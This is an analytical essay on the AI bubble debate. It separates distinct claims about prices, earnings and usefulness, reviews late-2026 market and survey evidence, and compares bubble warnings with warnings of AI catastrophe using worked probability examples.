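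Someone whose estimate changes a lot after rewriting the argument was probably responding partly to its form, and can then work out which list left something out. If the estimate hardly changes, the disagreement must lie in particular premises. Much of the disagreement between Carlsmith in 2021 and Soares concerns what would happen if such AI existed and were very hard to make safe. Soares gave catastrophe a 95% chance in that case, while Carlsmith's last three figures multiply to 25%.

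## Separating the claims inside the AI bubble debate

The two sides of the AI bubble debate use the word "bubble" differently. Someone who calls AI a bubble may mean that share prices will fall, that prices exceed any plausible earnings, that revenue will never cover the spending, or that the technology does not work. One of these claims can be true while another is false. In the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, investors were right that the internet would change the economy, yet they lost most of the money they put into companies such as Pets.com.

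### Four claims and how to test them

The claim that prices will fall is the easiest to test. In October 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, suggested looking for a 20% drop in the Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, that lasts six months. He gave this a chance of about 25% within the next few years. That may sound gloomy, but he also noted that the wider market had fallen that far about five times in 50 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one such fall in any three years is

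1 − 0.9³ = 27%

A prediction that prices will fall at some point therefore says little about AI in particular.

A large fall in share prices would not prove that earlier buyers had paid too much, either. Suppose a share will be worth $1,000 if AI transforms the economy, which has a 10% chance, and $50 if it doesn't. A fair price is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 50, or $145. There is then a 90% chance that the share will lose about two thirds of its value and people will say the bubble has burst, even though $145 was a reasonable price.

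Mowshowitz therefore treated a lasting fall separately from a mispricing like that of 2000, when no plausible forecast of future cash flows could justify the prices. He thought a fall might well happen, but did not think AI shares were mispriced in this way. An AI bubble, in the strict sense, is a mispricing, and one test for it is to work out how fast earnings must grow to justify the price. The shares he was discussing cost about 28 times the coming year's expected earnings. If an investor wants a return of 10% a year and expects the shares to sell for a more ordinary 18 times earnings in five years, earnings must grow by about 20% a year, close to the growth rate he cited. If they grew by 10% instead, the investor would make less than 1% a year. People who agree on all the current figures can therefore disagree about whether there is a bubble because they expect different growth.

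The answer can also differ between parts of the market. *Six reasons to think there's an AI bubble* (Lee and Thompson, 2025) describes Thinking Machines, a start-up that raised $2 billion before it had released a product and was soon discussing a valuation of $50 billion, more than Ford's. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said there was obviously a bubble in private companies like this. Someone can agree with him and still think that Google's shares are fairly priced.

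A test of whether revenue will cover spending has to count every cost over the right period. According to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, the research group Epoch AI did this for GPT-5 and found that OpenAI earned more from the model than it spent running it, but replaced it before the profit had covered its development. The annual cost of chips also depends on how long they last. A company that spends $60 billion on chips and spreads the cost over six years records $10 billion a year. If it has to replace them after two, the true cost is $30 billion a year. Lee and Thompson think critics exaggerate this danger, since customers were still renting chips that first went on sale in 2020.

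The claim that the technology doesn't work should be tested by measurement, because users can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a study published in July 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, 16 programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The tools dated from early 2025, and another study that year found that productivity rose by 26% to 39% at organisations that adopted an AI coding agent. By 2026 the general claim was false. The Argument reports that about 30% of Fortune 500 companies had contracts with a leading AI start-up, and that GPT-4-level performance cost about a thousandth of what it did when GPT-4 came out.

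### How one claim turns into another

Lee and Thompson noticed that experts kept citing the same dozen or so statistics. People who expected a crash cited how much the big technology companies were spending, while people who did not expect one cited how much those companies were earning. People who thought AI would soon match human abilities cited a METR study of how long a task AI could complete, while doubters cited METR's study of programmers. Both statistics in each pair can be true, so citing one does not refute the other.

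Their six strongest arguments for a bubble also support different conclusions.

| Argument | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Five technology giants invested $106 billion in one quarter, almost 1.4% of US output | Spending may exceed what customers will ever pay |
| Start-ups with barely any product raise billions | Some prices exceed plausible earnings |
| Programmers were slower with AI but thought they were faster | The technology may be less useful than its users believe |
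| AI companies finance their own customers | Reported revenue may overstate demand |
| Companies build data centers through separate entities and write off chips slowly | Costs may be higher than they look |
| Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centers | A downturn could leave it unable to pay its debts |

Someone could accept the argument about Oracle's debts and reject the one about programmers, though a reader who accepts all six arguments may feel that the case for a bubble is six times as strong. Some of the arguments also depend on a further fact. To illustrate the financing of customers, Lee and Thompson imagine that one of them lends the other $10 to buy the lender's lemonade. Whether the lender has really earned $10 depends on whether his friend keeps buying after the loan runs out.

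The Argument's article is about the columnist Ed Zitron, who has called AI a bubble since March 2024. At first he mainly argued that businesses barely used AI and would not use it more unless it improved greatly, and he quoted companies that reported no effect on their revenue. In summer 2024 he predicted that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked" and said it was not getting much more efficient. Both claims were wrong. By most measures AI improved faster from 2024 to 2026 than in the two years before, costs fell sharply, and business use grew rapidly. Zitron also said several times that the bubble was about to burst.

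By 2026 he relied much more on accusations of fraud. He suggested that OpenAI was counting free use of its products as revenue, though he said he had no proof. Alleging fraud protects his conclusion from nearly any financial result, because a critic who thinks the accounts are false can dismiss good figures. He also argued both that companies were building too many data centers and that many planned ones were not going ahead, but The Argument points out that the second problem would reduce the first.

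The article suggests that sceptics would have a better argument if they accepted that people pay for AI coding tools because they are useful, and then asked whether that market is big enough to pay for the industry's plans. American software workers earn about $250 billion a year in total. If AI companies captured a fifth of that, they would take in $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's annual revenue from all its products in November 2026. Coding in America alone therefore looks too small, though programmers elsewhere and other kinds of work would add to the total.

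Optimists also move between claims. The Argument's writer pays $100 a month for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and gets more than $100 of value from it. This is evidence that the technology works, but it doesn't show whether $100 covers what Anthropic spends to provide it. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk counts both the view that chatbots are incompetent and the view that AI companies are overvalued as denial. In reply to the dot-com comparison, he says the Nasdaq is now four times as high as it was before that crash. A fourfold rise over 25 years is only 5.7% a year before dividends. It shows that the internet mattered, but people who bought at the peak still overpaid.

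### What the evidence supported in late 2026

On 25 November 2026 the Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, fell during trading to 20% below its early-October record. The fall had erased more than $8.5 trillion in market value, according to 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026). The index ended the month 13% to 14% below its peak but still up about 7% for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). Technology shares dropped again on 4 December. Mowshowitz's test requires a fall that lasts six months, so the market cannot meet it before about June 2027.

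The fall had several causes, and not all of them concern the value of AI. Nvidia accounted for about 23% of it, and investors were reacting to the sudden departure and return of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Opponents of new data centers won seats in the November elections, which made investors expect less spending on chips. The third-quarter accounts of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon are more relevant to the value of AI, because they showed that AI spending had pushed the companies' cash flow below zero. Even so, a company that spends heavily on data centers this year may earn the money back later.

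In Bank of America's monthly survey for November, 169 fund managers overseeing $461 billion answered questions that bear on different claims. A record 38% thought companies were overinvesting, and 52% expected one of the largest data-center operators to announce a spending cut within six months (John, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, 2026). Asked about the biggest risk to markets, 34% chose an AI bubble, making it the most common answer, up from 23% in October (Kommersant, *Bank of America*, 2026). Someone may name an outcome as the biggest risk while thinking it unlikely, so this result doesn't show that a third of fund managers believed there was a bubble. None of these questions was about whether prices exceeded plausible earnings.

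The investors Ken Griffin and Howard Marks disagreed in October about whether there was an AI bubble. Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel, said the boom had almost certainly become one, but expected the surviving companies to lead their markets for decades, as Amazon did after 2000. Marks, of Oaktree Capital, said it was not yet a true bubble, because investors in a bubble are oblivious to the risk and current investors were not, according to 澎湃新闻's *三位华尔街大佬激辩AI泡沫* (2026). Marks defined a bubble by investors' state of mind, so he and Griffin could agree about every price and still disagree about whether there was a bubble.

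By Marks's definition, the growing worry in November's survey was evidence against a bubble, though many people would read it as evidence for one. But worried investors don't always act cautiously. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that fund managers kept only 3.6% of their assets in cash. Although they had cut their technology holdings sharply, the share of managers holding more technology than their benchmark still exceeded the share holding less by 12 percentage points.

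Both sides of the bubble debate can cite Anthropic. According to The Argument, its reported monthly revenue rose from $700 million in December 2025 to between $2.3 billion and $2.5 billion in April 2026, figures that Zitron thinks are too large to be true. Yet on 24 November its shares fell below their IPO price of $83, 凤凰网 reports. A company's share price can fall while its revenue grows fast, because buyers may already have paid for even faster growth.

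Whether revenue will cover spending also depends on how fast revenue grows. Suppose a company takes in $40 billion a year and has promised to spend $480 billion. Its revenue would add up to that sum in 12 years if it stayed flat, in nearly five if it grew by 50% a year, and in less than four if it doubled every year. These times are minimums because the company would also have other bills to pay.

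OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, more than twice the rate it had announced in March. But it had hardly changed in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's own target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) notes that shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss on the day of the report. Missing a target is stronger evidence about whether revenue will cover spending than an awkward interview with an executive, because the company presumably based its plans on hitting the target. But it doesn't prove that revenue will never cover spending.

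### The motives that each side alleges

In *Bubble Politics*, written after GPT-5 came out in the summer of 2025, Anton Leicht argues that people enjoy talking about an AI bubble for reasons unrelated to the facts. If AI is a bubble, those who ignored it were wise to wait and have missed little. Mowshowitz suspected that calling AI a bubble had become good for one's social status. Others point to dislike of the technology or the industry. Mounk quotes a *New Yorker* essayist who calls AI "frankly gross" and admits never having used ChatGPT.

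Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who began working with neural networks in 1989, argues in an essay for VentureBeat that the bubble story is a "societal defense mechanism". He thinks people are in denial, the first stage of grief, because they may soon no longer be the most intelligent beings on the planet. His evidence is mainly that AI keeps improving and that companies keep buying it. He cites a survey in which 85% of organisations had increased their AI investment in 2025, but companies would also invest heavily during a bubble, and he doesn't compare share prices with earnings.

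Grief could explain why someone refuses to believe that AI works, but it poorly explains why someone thinks AI shares cost too much. A person can dread what AI will do and also think Nvidia is overpriced. Griffin expects AI to seriously disrupt white-collar employment, and he still calls the boom a bubble. Fund managers who hold extra technology shares have a financial reason to deny a bubble, yet many of them worry about one.

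People who reject the idea of a bubble often own AI shares. Mowshowitz quotes an investor who had borrowed money to buy shares, with large bets on Google, Amazon and the chipmaker TSMC. He had seen so many terrible arguments for a bubble, and so few good ones, that he became more confident there wasn't one and increased his bet. Mowshowitz agreed with the reasoning, though not with the borrowing. One of his readers objected that every idea attracts bad criticism, whether it is right or wrong. If so, bad arguments for a bubble are about equally likely whether or not there is one, and they should not change anyone's mind. The lack of good arguments is stronger evidence, but an investor with money at stake may not be the best judge of which arguments are good.

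People in this debate also have reputations to protect. Zitron's newsletter reportedly has 80,000 subscribers, many of whom presumably want to read that AI is failing. Leicht writes that experts who advise governments on AI mostly earned their credibility by predicting fast progress and would find a crash embarrassing. Even an insider can gain by calling AI a bubble. Leicht thinks Sam Altman did so to be able to say he had warned people if prices fell. This is a guess about Altman's motive, and he may simply have believed what he said.

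If jobs and shareholdings strongly shaped opinion, people who work in AI should be less likely than others to see a bubble. In an informal poll of Mowshowitz's readers, 42.5% of AI workers and 41.7% of everyone else said there was a bubble. The result is slight evidence against a large effect of self-interest. But people chose whether to answer, and those who read an AI newsletter are unlike the general public even if they work elsewhere. Some respondents who work outside AI may also own AI shares. Two influences could have cancelled out, for example if AI workers had a financial reason to say no but knew more about weak companies in their field. Respondents could also have meant any of the four claims by "bubble".

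### How a crash could affect attention to AI risk

Leicht mainly worries that a crash would discredit people who warn about AI even if the technology kept advancing. He argues that investors can't buy AI progress itself, only shares in particular companies, and many of these bets conflict. If a few countries run data centers for the whole world, money spent on national data centers elsewhere will be wasted. If the companies that build AI models capture most of the profits, firms that sell products based on those models will suffer. As the outcome becomes clearer, some of these investments will fail, however well AI does.

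Nervous investors and politicians could then turn these losses into a general fall. AI companies rely on governments for permits, favourable rules and large contracts, so they would be worth less if politicians lost interest. Leicht expects progress to continue anyway, because the leading developers are less exposed and have already arranged most of their computing power for the next few years.

He predicts that policymakers would trust AI experts less, since many of those experts have stressed only the most impressive results and investment figures. Policies to promote AI would also lose support. Measures against catastrophic risks would be especially vulnerable because the case for them often depends on rapid progress and because they have few committed supporters in either American party. Populist politicians would also find it easier to dismiss serious claims about AI.

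The AI researcher Leo Gao has made a similar forecast. If there is a bubble and it bursts, he expects the common view to change from human-level AI being inevitable to it being impossible, and he expects many people to be unable to resist the pressure to conform. Someone who had predicted that human-level AI would arrive soon would then look worse than if the prediction had failed without a crash.

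Some loss of confidence after a crash would be reasonable. Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress is stalling, and that a crash is twice as likely if it is stalling as if it isn't. A crash should then raise that estimate to 46%. Leicht and Gao fear that people would treat the crash as near-proof of a stall. The strength of the evidence also depends on what caused the crash, since a fall that follows an election or a chief executive's resignation is hardly evidence about the technology.

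The market fall of autumn 2026 supports part of Leicht's argument. AI share prices proved sensitive to politics, but politics affected prices more than prices affected politics, because victories by data-center opponents came before much of the fall and helped to cause it. It is too early to tell whether the fall has made legislators less interested in AI's dangers.

Leicht may also be too confident that a crash would leave progress almost unaffected. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked how AI companies would pay for huge data centers if investors stopped supplying money. The question is serious now that AI spending has pushed cash flow below zero even at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. Mowshowitz expected a crash to slow progress slightly. If a crash slowed progress a lot, policymakers might pay less attention to the risks but would have more time to deal with them.

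Leicht advises experts whose reputations depend on rapid progress to keep quiet for a while after a crash. He thinks it is too late for them to qualify their old predictions, because sceptics would present any qualifications as further signs of collapse. He also thinks a crash might help by persuading policymakers to stop judging the danger by how well the latest product is doing, since some of the most serious risks come from systems that AI companies use internally and never sell.

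## Comparing the danger debate with the bubble debate

People who warn of an AI catastrophe and people who warn of an AI crash hear many of the same replies. Some writers treat the two debates as parallel because in each, one side warns of a disaster and the other calls the warning hype. They also say that people often accept a style of argument in one debate that they reject in the other.

The columnist Matthew Yglesias (2026) argues in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that people who fear extinction share the optimists' belief that AI will transform the world, so for an investor the opposite of their view is "it's all a bubble". In 2024 the journalist Casey Newton similarly distinguished a camp that thinks "AI is real and dangerous" from one that thinks "AI is fake and it sucks". Riley (2024) objects in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* that Newton was wrong about both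 who the sceptics are and what they believe.

Other writers have noticed similarities in how people argue. The blogger chluebi, in *A Modern Luddite Guidebook to AI Discourse*, complains that supporters and opponents of AI switch arguments, and even assumptions, while keeping the same verdict. A reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quoted the line that extreme "hypers and anti-hypers are often cut from the same cloth", since both exaggerate a small truth to get attention. These are impressions, as none of these writers counted how often the same person applies different standards in the two debates.

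### False alarms, dates and motives

Both kinds of warning have a record of apparent false alarms. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu checked a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron also thought Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow, but both have grown faster since.

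Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, argues that the industry probably is in one, and has elsewhere made a complaint like Luu's about the danger debate. Bouchard compares forecasters who keep postponing the arrival of human-level AI to Elon Musk, who has promised self-driving cars within a year almost every year since about 2018. One of Bouchard's examples was *AI 2027*, a scenario whose expected date had slipped to 2029. Dates can also move closer, however. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, writes that the group behind that scenario now expects AI to match an AI laboratory's researchers sometime in 2027, though this may not be the same milestone.

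A false alarm is stronger evidence against the judgment of the person who raised it than against the existence of the danger. Suppose a danger, if real, has a 10% chance of striking each year. The chance of three quiet years is then 73% if the danger is real and 100% if it isn't, so someone who thought it 50% likely to be real should still think it 42% likely after those years. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance of disaster in the same period left only a 10% chance of the quiet that followed, so their judgment should lose much more credibility.

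Critics also object to warnings without a date. Many claims about a bubble lack one, including Bouchard's, which allows that the crash could come in six months or in three years. Most warnings of catastrophe used to lack one too, but some now have dates. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 gave a "maybe 20%" chance that AI would make normal life impossible within a year, through death, enslavement or damage such as war. Critics can reject a dated forecast without denying every risk. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses the idea that humanity might be gone in five years but thinks many of AI's risks are real.

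Even with a date, a forecast of 20% is hard to refute. Shlegeris gives an 80% chance that life will be normal in November 2027, and a complete sceptic would give nearly 100%. It would take about three normal years with forecasts like these to halve the odds that Shlegeris's view is right.

Both sides also question each other's motives. Luu notes that AI sceptics often dismiss anyone who disagrees as a self-interested liar, and responds by listing his own holdings, which are mostly index funds. The critic Paris Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products sound more capable. In an online discussion, a writer who fears extinction compared people who deny AI's abilities to flat-earthers. A reader replied that the comparison better fits how outsiders see the AI safety community, as a small group that spends its time collecting evidence for an extreme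 belief.

Some of these accusations contradict one another. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin that extinction warnings help companies attract investment. A philosopher who blogs as Prediction Market Prof (2026) guesses in *There's a 100% Chance AI is Going to Kill Us All* that companies issue the same warnings because they are about to cut their spending. An alleged motive counts as evidence only if the companies would have kept quiet without it, and neither writer shows that they would have.

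### "Are you short the market?"

Selling a share short means borrowing it, selling it, and hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. A put option is a safer way to bet on a fall. It gives its owner the right to sell the share at a fixed price until a certain date, so the most the owner can lose is what the option cost.

The economist Tyler Cowen has long asked people who fear an AI catastrophe why they don't make such bets. Advisor Perspectives (2023) published an early version of the challenge, which noted that fear of doom did not show up in market prices. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen replies to the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Chivers thinks shorting would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen answers that most bad scenarios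 include a crisis during which investors could still collect, so worriers should spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only if prices fall a long way. He suspects they don't because "deep down" they know AI won't be that bad.

Whether Cowen is right depends on how soon the worrier expects trouble and how much warning there will be. Suppose a put costs $5,000 and pays $100,000 if the market crashes within a year. It breaks even on average if the chance of a crash is 5%.

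1. A worrier puts the chance of a crash for ordinary reasons at 4% a year.
2. The worrier also puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 1% a year, and thinks that half of all catastrophes would begin with a crisis that crashes the market while people can still collect. This adds 0.5%.
3. The total is 4.5%, so the put is worth $4,500 on average, less than it costs.

Someone who expected a 20% chance of a catastrophe within the year, and made the same assumption about warning, would get a 14% chance of a payout instead. The put would then be worth $14,000, and Cowen's question would be a good one. Insurance that loses money on average can also be worth buying, but only if the money would help when it arrived. Timing matters here too, because someone who expects the crisis sometime in the next 20 years may have to renew the put every year, and could spend $100,000 to collect $100,000.

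Not owning puts is also weak evidence of insincerity. If 95% of sincere worriers own none, and 99% of people who secretly doubt the danger own none, the Bayes factor in favour of sincerity is 0.96. One of two common replies in Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* is that worriers got rich by buying Nvidia. This is no better as evidence of sincerity, because optimists bought Nvidia too. Yglesias reports that the investment advice he has heard from safety advocates is mostly bullish, and he finds it a little embarrassing that their view is so hard to tell from optimism.

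Evidence from interest rates has the same weakness. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that investors who expected AI to transform the economy would drive rates up. People who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. Because both expectations raise rates, a high rate could not show that investors feared AI. It could also have a cause unrelated to AI. The ten-year US government bond yielded 5.02% on 4 December 2026, Xinhua reports, at a time when investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate within days.

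Cowen's question is a better fit for people who call AI a bubble, because they are making a claim about prices and could spend their winnings. Yet some of them don't bet either. Steve Eisman, who became famous for his trades in the 2008 financial crisis, is a prominent critic of the AI boom, but The Information's *Why Wall Street's Big, Bad Bears Aren't Ready to Bet Against AI* reported that leading pessimists were not ready to bet against it.

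They have a good reason to hesitate. Bouchard quotes Jeremy Grantham, an investor who called AI a bubble in March 2024, on the history of Amazon's shares. The shares rose 21-fold from the start of 1998 to their peak in 1999, then lost 92%. Someone who shorted $10,000 of them in January 1998 would have been down $200,000 at the peak, and few people could have raised the money to keep the position open. Even after the crash, the shares cost about 1.7 times their original price, so the short seller would still have lost $6,800 despite correctly predicting a crash.

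Someone who bets privately on a crash doesn't have to stay solvent through the peak, but the two sides have to define a crash. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet in which one person stakes $5,000 to win $25,000 if a crash happens by the end of 2026, so he breaks even at a probability of one in six. The bet defines a crash as at least two of the following: OpenAI's annual revenue is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in a quarter. He later cut his estimate of winning to about one in eight, at which he would lose $1,250 on average, because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are now far above those limits, so he will almost certainly lose, even though many people would call the Nasdaq-100's fall in November 2026 a crash.

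Some optimists use the market-bet argument in reverse. In *AI's double bubble trouble*, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argues that investors must have good reason to expect enormous returns, or they would not risk "hard-earned dollars". But investors also risked their own money on internet shares in 1999. Investments show what investors believe and are only indirect evidence of whether they are right.

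### Where the likeness fails

Investors get some feedback every day. On 4 December Nvidia's shares fell by 7.8% after a report that the company would file its accounts late, and the wider market fell too, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Such news is a noisy guide to what AI is worth, but earnings will eventually show whether investors were right. People who forecast extinction get no comparable correction. Past crashes also let people check how often financial warnings come true, which is impossible for extinction warnings because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

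The losses differ even more. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Matthew Scherer makes a good case that a crash would hurt many people besides speculators, because eight technology companies make up nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500 and workers' retirement savings are exposed to the debt behind data centers. Still, people recover from crashes, and some buyers profit from the low prices, whereas extinction is permanent.

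The larger and more permanent a possible loss, the less probable it needs to be for precautions to be worthwhile. An investor who can avoid a 40% loss by giving up 2% should do so if the chance of the loss is above 5%. For a permanent loss of everything, the threshold is far lower. People who warn of extinction sometimes forget that high stakes don't make a danger more likely, and their critics sometimes forget that high stakes are a reason to guard against it.

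Both warnings can be right. If "dangerous" means that AI poses a serious risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe, and "overvalued" means that AI is in a bubble in the strict sense, there are four possible views.

| | Overvalued | Not overvalued |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | Demis Hassabis, who backed calls to slow AI down and sees a bubble in some private companies | Tom Chivers, who sees a risk of extinction but thinks betting against the market would be a terrible idea |
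| **Not dangerous in this sense** | Scherer, who calls fears of extinction speculative and expects a crash | Jensen Huang, who denies that there is a bubble and has criticised end-of-the-world talk |

Hassabis and Chivers fit the table only loosely, because Hassabis was not talking about the whole market and Chivers was discussing what to buy rather than what shares are worth. But the table has places for people whom Newton's two camps would force together or apart. It also shows what is right in Yglesias's version of the mirror. Fast progress makes AI both more dangerous and more valuable, so evidence about progress tends to move people along the diagonal between Scherer and Chivers, though they can also hold views off that line.

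### Using one debate to settle the other

Scherer's title presents the bubble and the apocalypse as alternatives. He argues that language models only predict what text a user expects, without understanding the world, and that they have not measurably raised productivity across the economy. If so, AI could neither replace most workers nor destroy humanity, and the investors would be wrong. He thinks politicians such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who warns about both lost jobs and superintelligence, have uncritically accepted the industry's claims. Sanders's office warned that AI could replace 97 million jobs, an estimate based largely on asking ChatGPT which occupations were vulnerable.

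That is a poor way to produce a statistic, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Scherer's evidence about the technology is also out of date. It includes METR's study of programmers, who used tools from early 2025. His best argument for a crash does not require the technology to fail. Many data centers depend on loans that fall due within a few years, so he expects trouble even if an AI revolution arrives later than markets expect. If he is right, a crash is compatible with transformative AI, and the case for a bubble can't be used to argue that AI isn't dangerous.

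Scherer adds that accepting the premise that transformation is imminent lets the industry set the terms of debate. He concedes that this would not be an objection if the premise were true, so the argument still depends on what AI can do.

Bouchard's posts from late 2025 link the two debates to whether AI will keep improving. Bouchard argues that AI companies' valuations require large new abilities, but that the methods behind past improvements were reaching their limits. These methods included reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Bouchard cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that another leap in ability from that method would take a million times as much computing power. In Bouchard's view, the same limits make human-level AI very unlikely to arrive soon. Bouchard put the chance within a decade far below 0.05%, while many people in effective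 altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, put it above 50%. Bouchard hoped a crash would make them re-examine their reasoning, as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had in 2022.

One reader replied that the practical question was whether the chance of human-level AI was high enough to justify precautions. A crash would not show that the chance had been too low, the reader argued, just as an election forecaster who gives the eventual winner a 40% chance has not necessarily made a mistake. Bouchard objected that the posts were mainly about bad habits, such as accepting graphs with invented data, and that a badly inflated estimate can send money to the wrong kind of safety work even if some precautions are justified.

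Both had a point, but a crash could do little to close a gap this large. To move from a 50% to a 0.05% probability that human-level AI is near, a person needs evidence about 2,000 times as likely if it is far off as if it is near. Other readers pointed out that AI shares could crash because of export controls, trouble in Taiwan or one company's withdrawal.

Bouchard also gave a reason to doubt the connection. He read many analysts' reports and found that even optimistic investors were counting on ordinary products, such as customer-service chatbots and help with spreadsheets, rather than human-level AI. If investors never bet on human-level AI, their losses are weak evidence about it. Bouchard's answer was that failure at easy tasks is more informative than success. A computer's inability to play chess would be strong evidence against imminent human-level AI, while its ability to play is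 only weak evidence for it. That is reasonable, but a share price can also fall because a useful product grew more slowly than investors had hoped. In 2026 AI kept improving quickly, yet AI companies' shares fell sharply in the autumn, which is hard to reconcile with Bouchard's account of why they would fall.

### What a crash would show about danger

A crash is evidence about danger only through what it implies about progress. Suppose someone thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely, and makes these guesses:

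| | Chance of a crash | Chance of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 20% | 30% |
| Slow progress | 60% | 2% |

If fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% under fast progress and 2% under slow progress, the overall chance is 16%. If a crash is three times as likely under slow progress, then after a crash the chance of fast progress falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 9%. A person who refused to make this change would be ignoring evidence, but a 9% chance of catastrophe is still a great danger.

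The rule also applies when there is no crash. If the market holds up, the chance of fast progress rises to 67% and the chance of catastrophe to 21%. People who would count only a crash or only a boom are not using the market as evidence. As one of Bouchard's readers pointed out, anyone who would treat a collapse as a sign that human-level AI is far away should treat a boom as a sign that it is near.

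Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that each main claim about superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and scale, for example that AI will automate AI research and that it will do so within a few years. A crash in AI investment would mostly be evidence about speed. It might show that investors had expected too much too soon, but it would not show that AI had stopped developing in the same direction or that anyone had learned how to control it.

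### Swapping the subject

A reader can check an argument from either debate by applying the same reasoning to the other debate. If the reasoning seems weak there, the reader should look for a difference between the two cases that explains why.

| Original argument | With the subject swapped | A difference that might matter |
|---|---|---|
| They have predicted a crash for years, so we can ignore them | They have predicted a catastrophe for years, so we can ignore them | People can recover from a crash they ignored |
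| Investors are risking their own money, so the returns must be real | Researchers gave up valuable shares to warn us, so the danger must be real | Fund managers often risk other people's money |
| You would short the market if you really feared AI | You would short the market if you really thought AI was a bubble | Winners can collect after a crash |
| Even a 5% chance of catastrophe justifies drastic action | Even a 5% chance of a crash justifies drastic action | Extinction is permanent |

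A difference between the two cases has to support the conclusion drawn from it. Someone who takes Schmidt's investors seriously but dismisses Jacob Coxon's costly resignation from Anthropic can't defend this by saying that investors study a company's accounts while Coxon was guessing about the future, because investors in AI are guessing about the future too. A better defence would be that thousands of investors have reached a similar judgement and only a few employees have resigned, although the investors may be copying one another.

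If no difference holds up, the reader has been using two standards and should change their mind about one of the arguments. The swap cannot show which one, because both versions may be bad. For example, "They have a motive to say that" does not refute a claim, whether the speaker is selling shares in an AI company or subscriptions to a newsletter that predicts the company's collapse.

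## Estimating the size of the bias and reducing it

Someone who discovers they have been using two standards knows that their judgement is biased, but not by how much. Experiments such as those in *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) show that wishes can distort how people rate a study, but each experiment measures a judgement made in a few minutes. An opinion about AI risk comes from years of reading, remembering and talking, and small biases in each could add up to a large one.

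Seth Herd worked on a US government programme about bias in intelligence analysis before moving to AI safety. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, he tried to estimate the total bias. He calls his numbers very rough and invites readers to substitute their own.

### How the estimate works

Herd divides thinking into four stages: choosing how to frame a question, selecting evidence, evaluating it and remembering it. He counts each stage twice, once for a person's own bias and once for the bias of the people they trust. He gives each of these eight stages a number that works like a Bayes factor but measures distortion instead of evidence. A factor of 1.25 means the stage raises the odds on the favoured answer 25% above what they should be. Framing, evaluation and memory have the same factor both times, so each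 has only one row in the table.

| Stage | Very careful | Careful about evidence | Typical | Echo chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by the person | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Selection by people they trust | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Framing (counts twice) | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Memory (counts twice) | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Evaluation (counts twice) | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| All eight multiplied | 1.6 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 64 |
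| After adjustment | 1.4 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 45 |
| Confidence when 50% is right | 58% | 70% | 87% | 98% |

The second column is Herd's caricature of an average scientist, who looks at all the evidence but is attached to a favourite way of framing the question. The third is meant to resemble the average participant in a psychology study. Herd says he aspires to the first column but doesn't claim to belong there.

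The adjustment allows for biases that don't all push the same way. Herd guesses a correlation of 0.7 and applies it to the part of the total above 1. For the typical thinker this gives

1 + 0.7 × (9.0 − 1) = 6.6

If a fair reading of the evidence would put the odds at 1 to 1, this person ends up at 6.6 to 1, or 87% sure. If a fair estimate would be 10%, the same bias would raise this person's estimate to 42%, and an equally strong bias in the other direction would lower it to under 2%.

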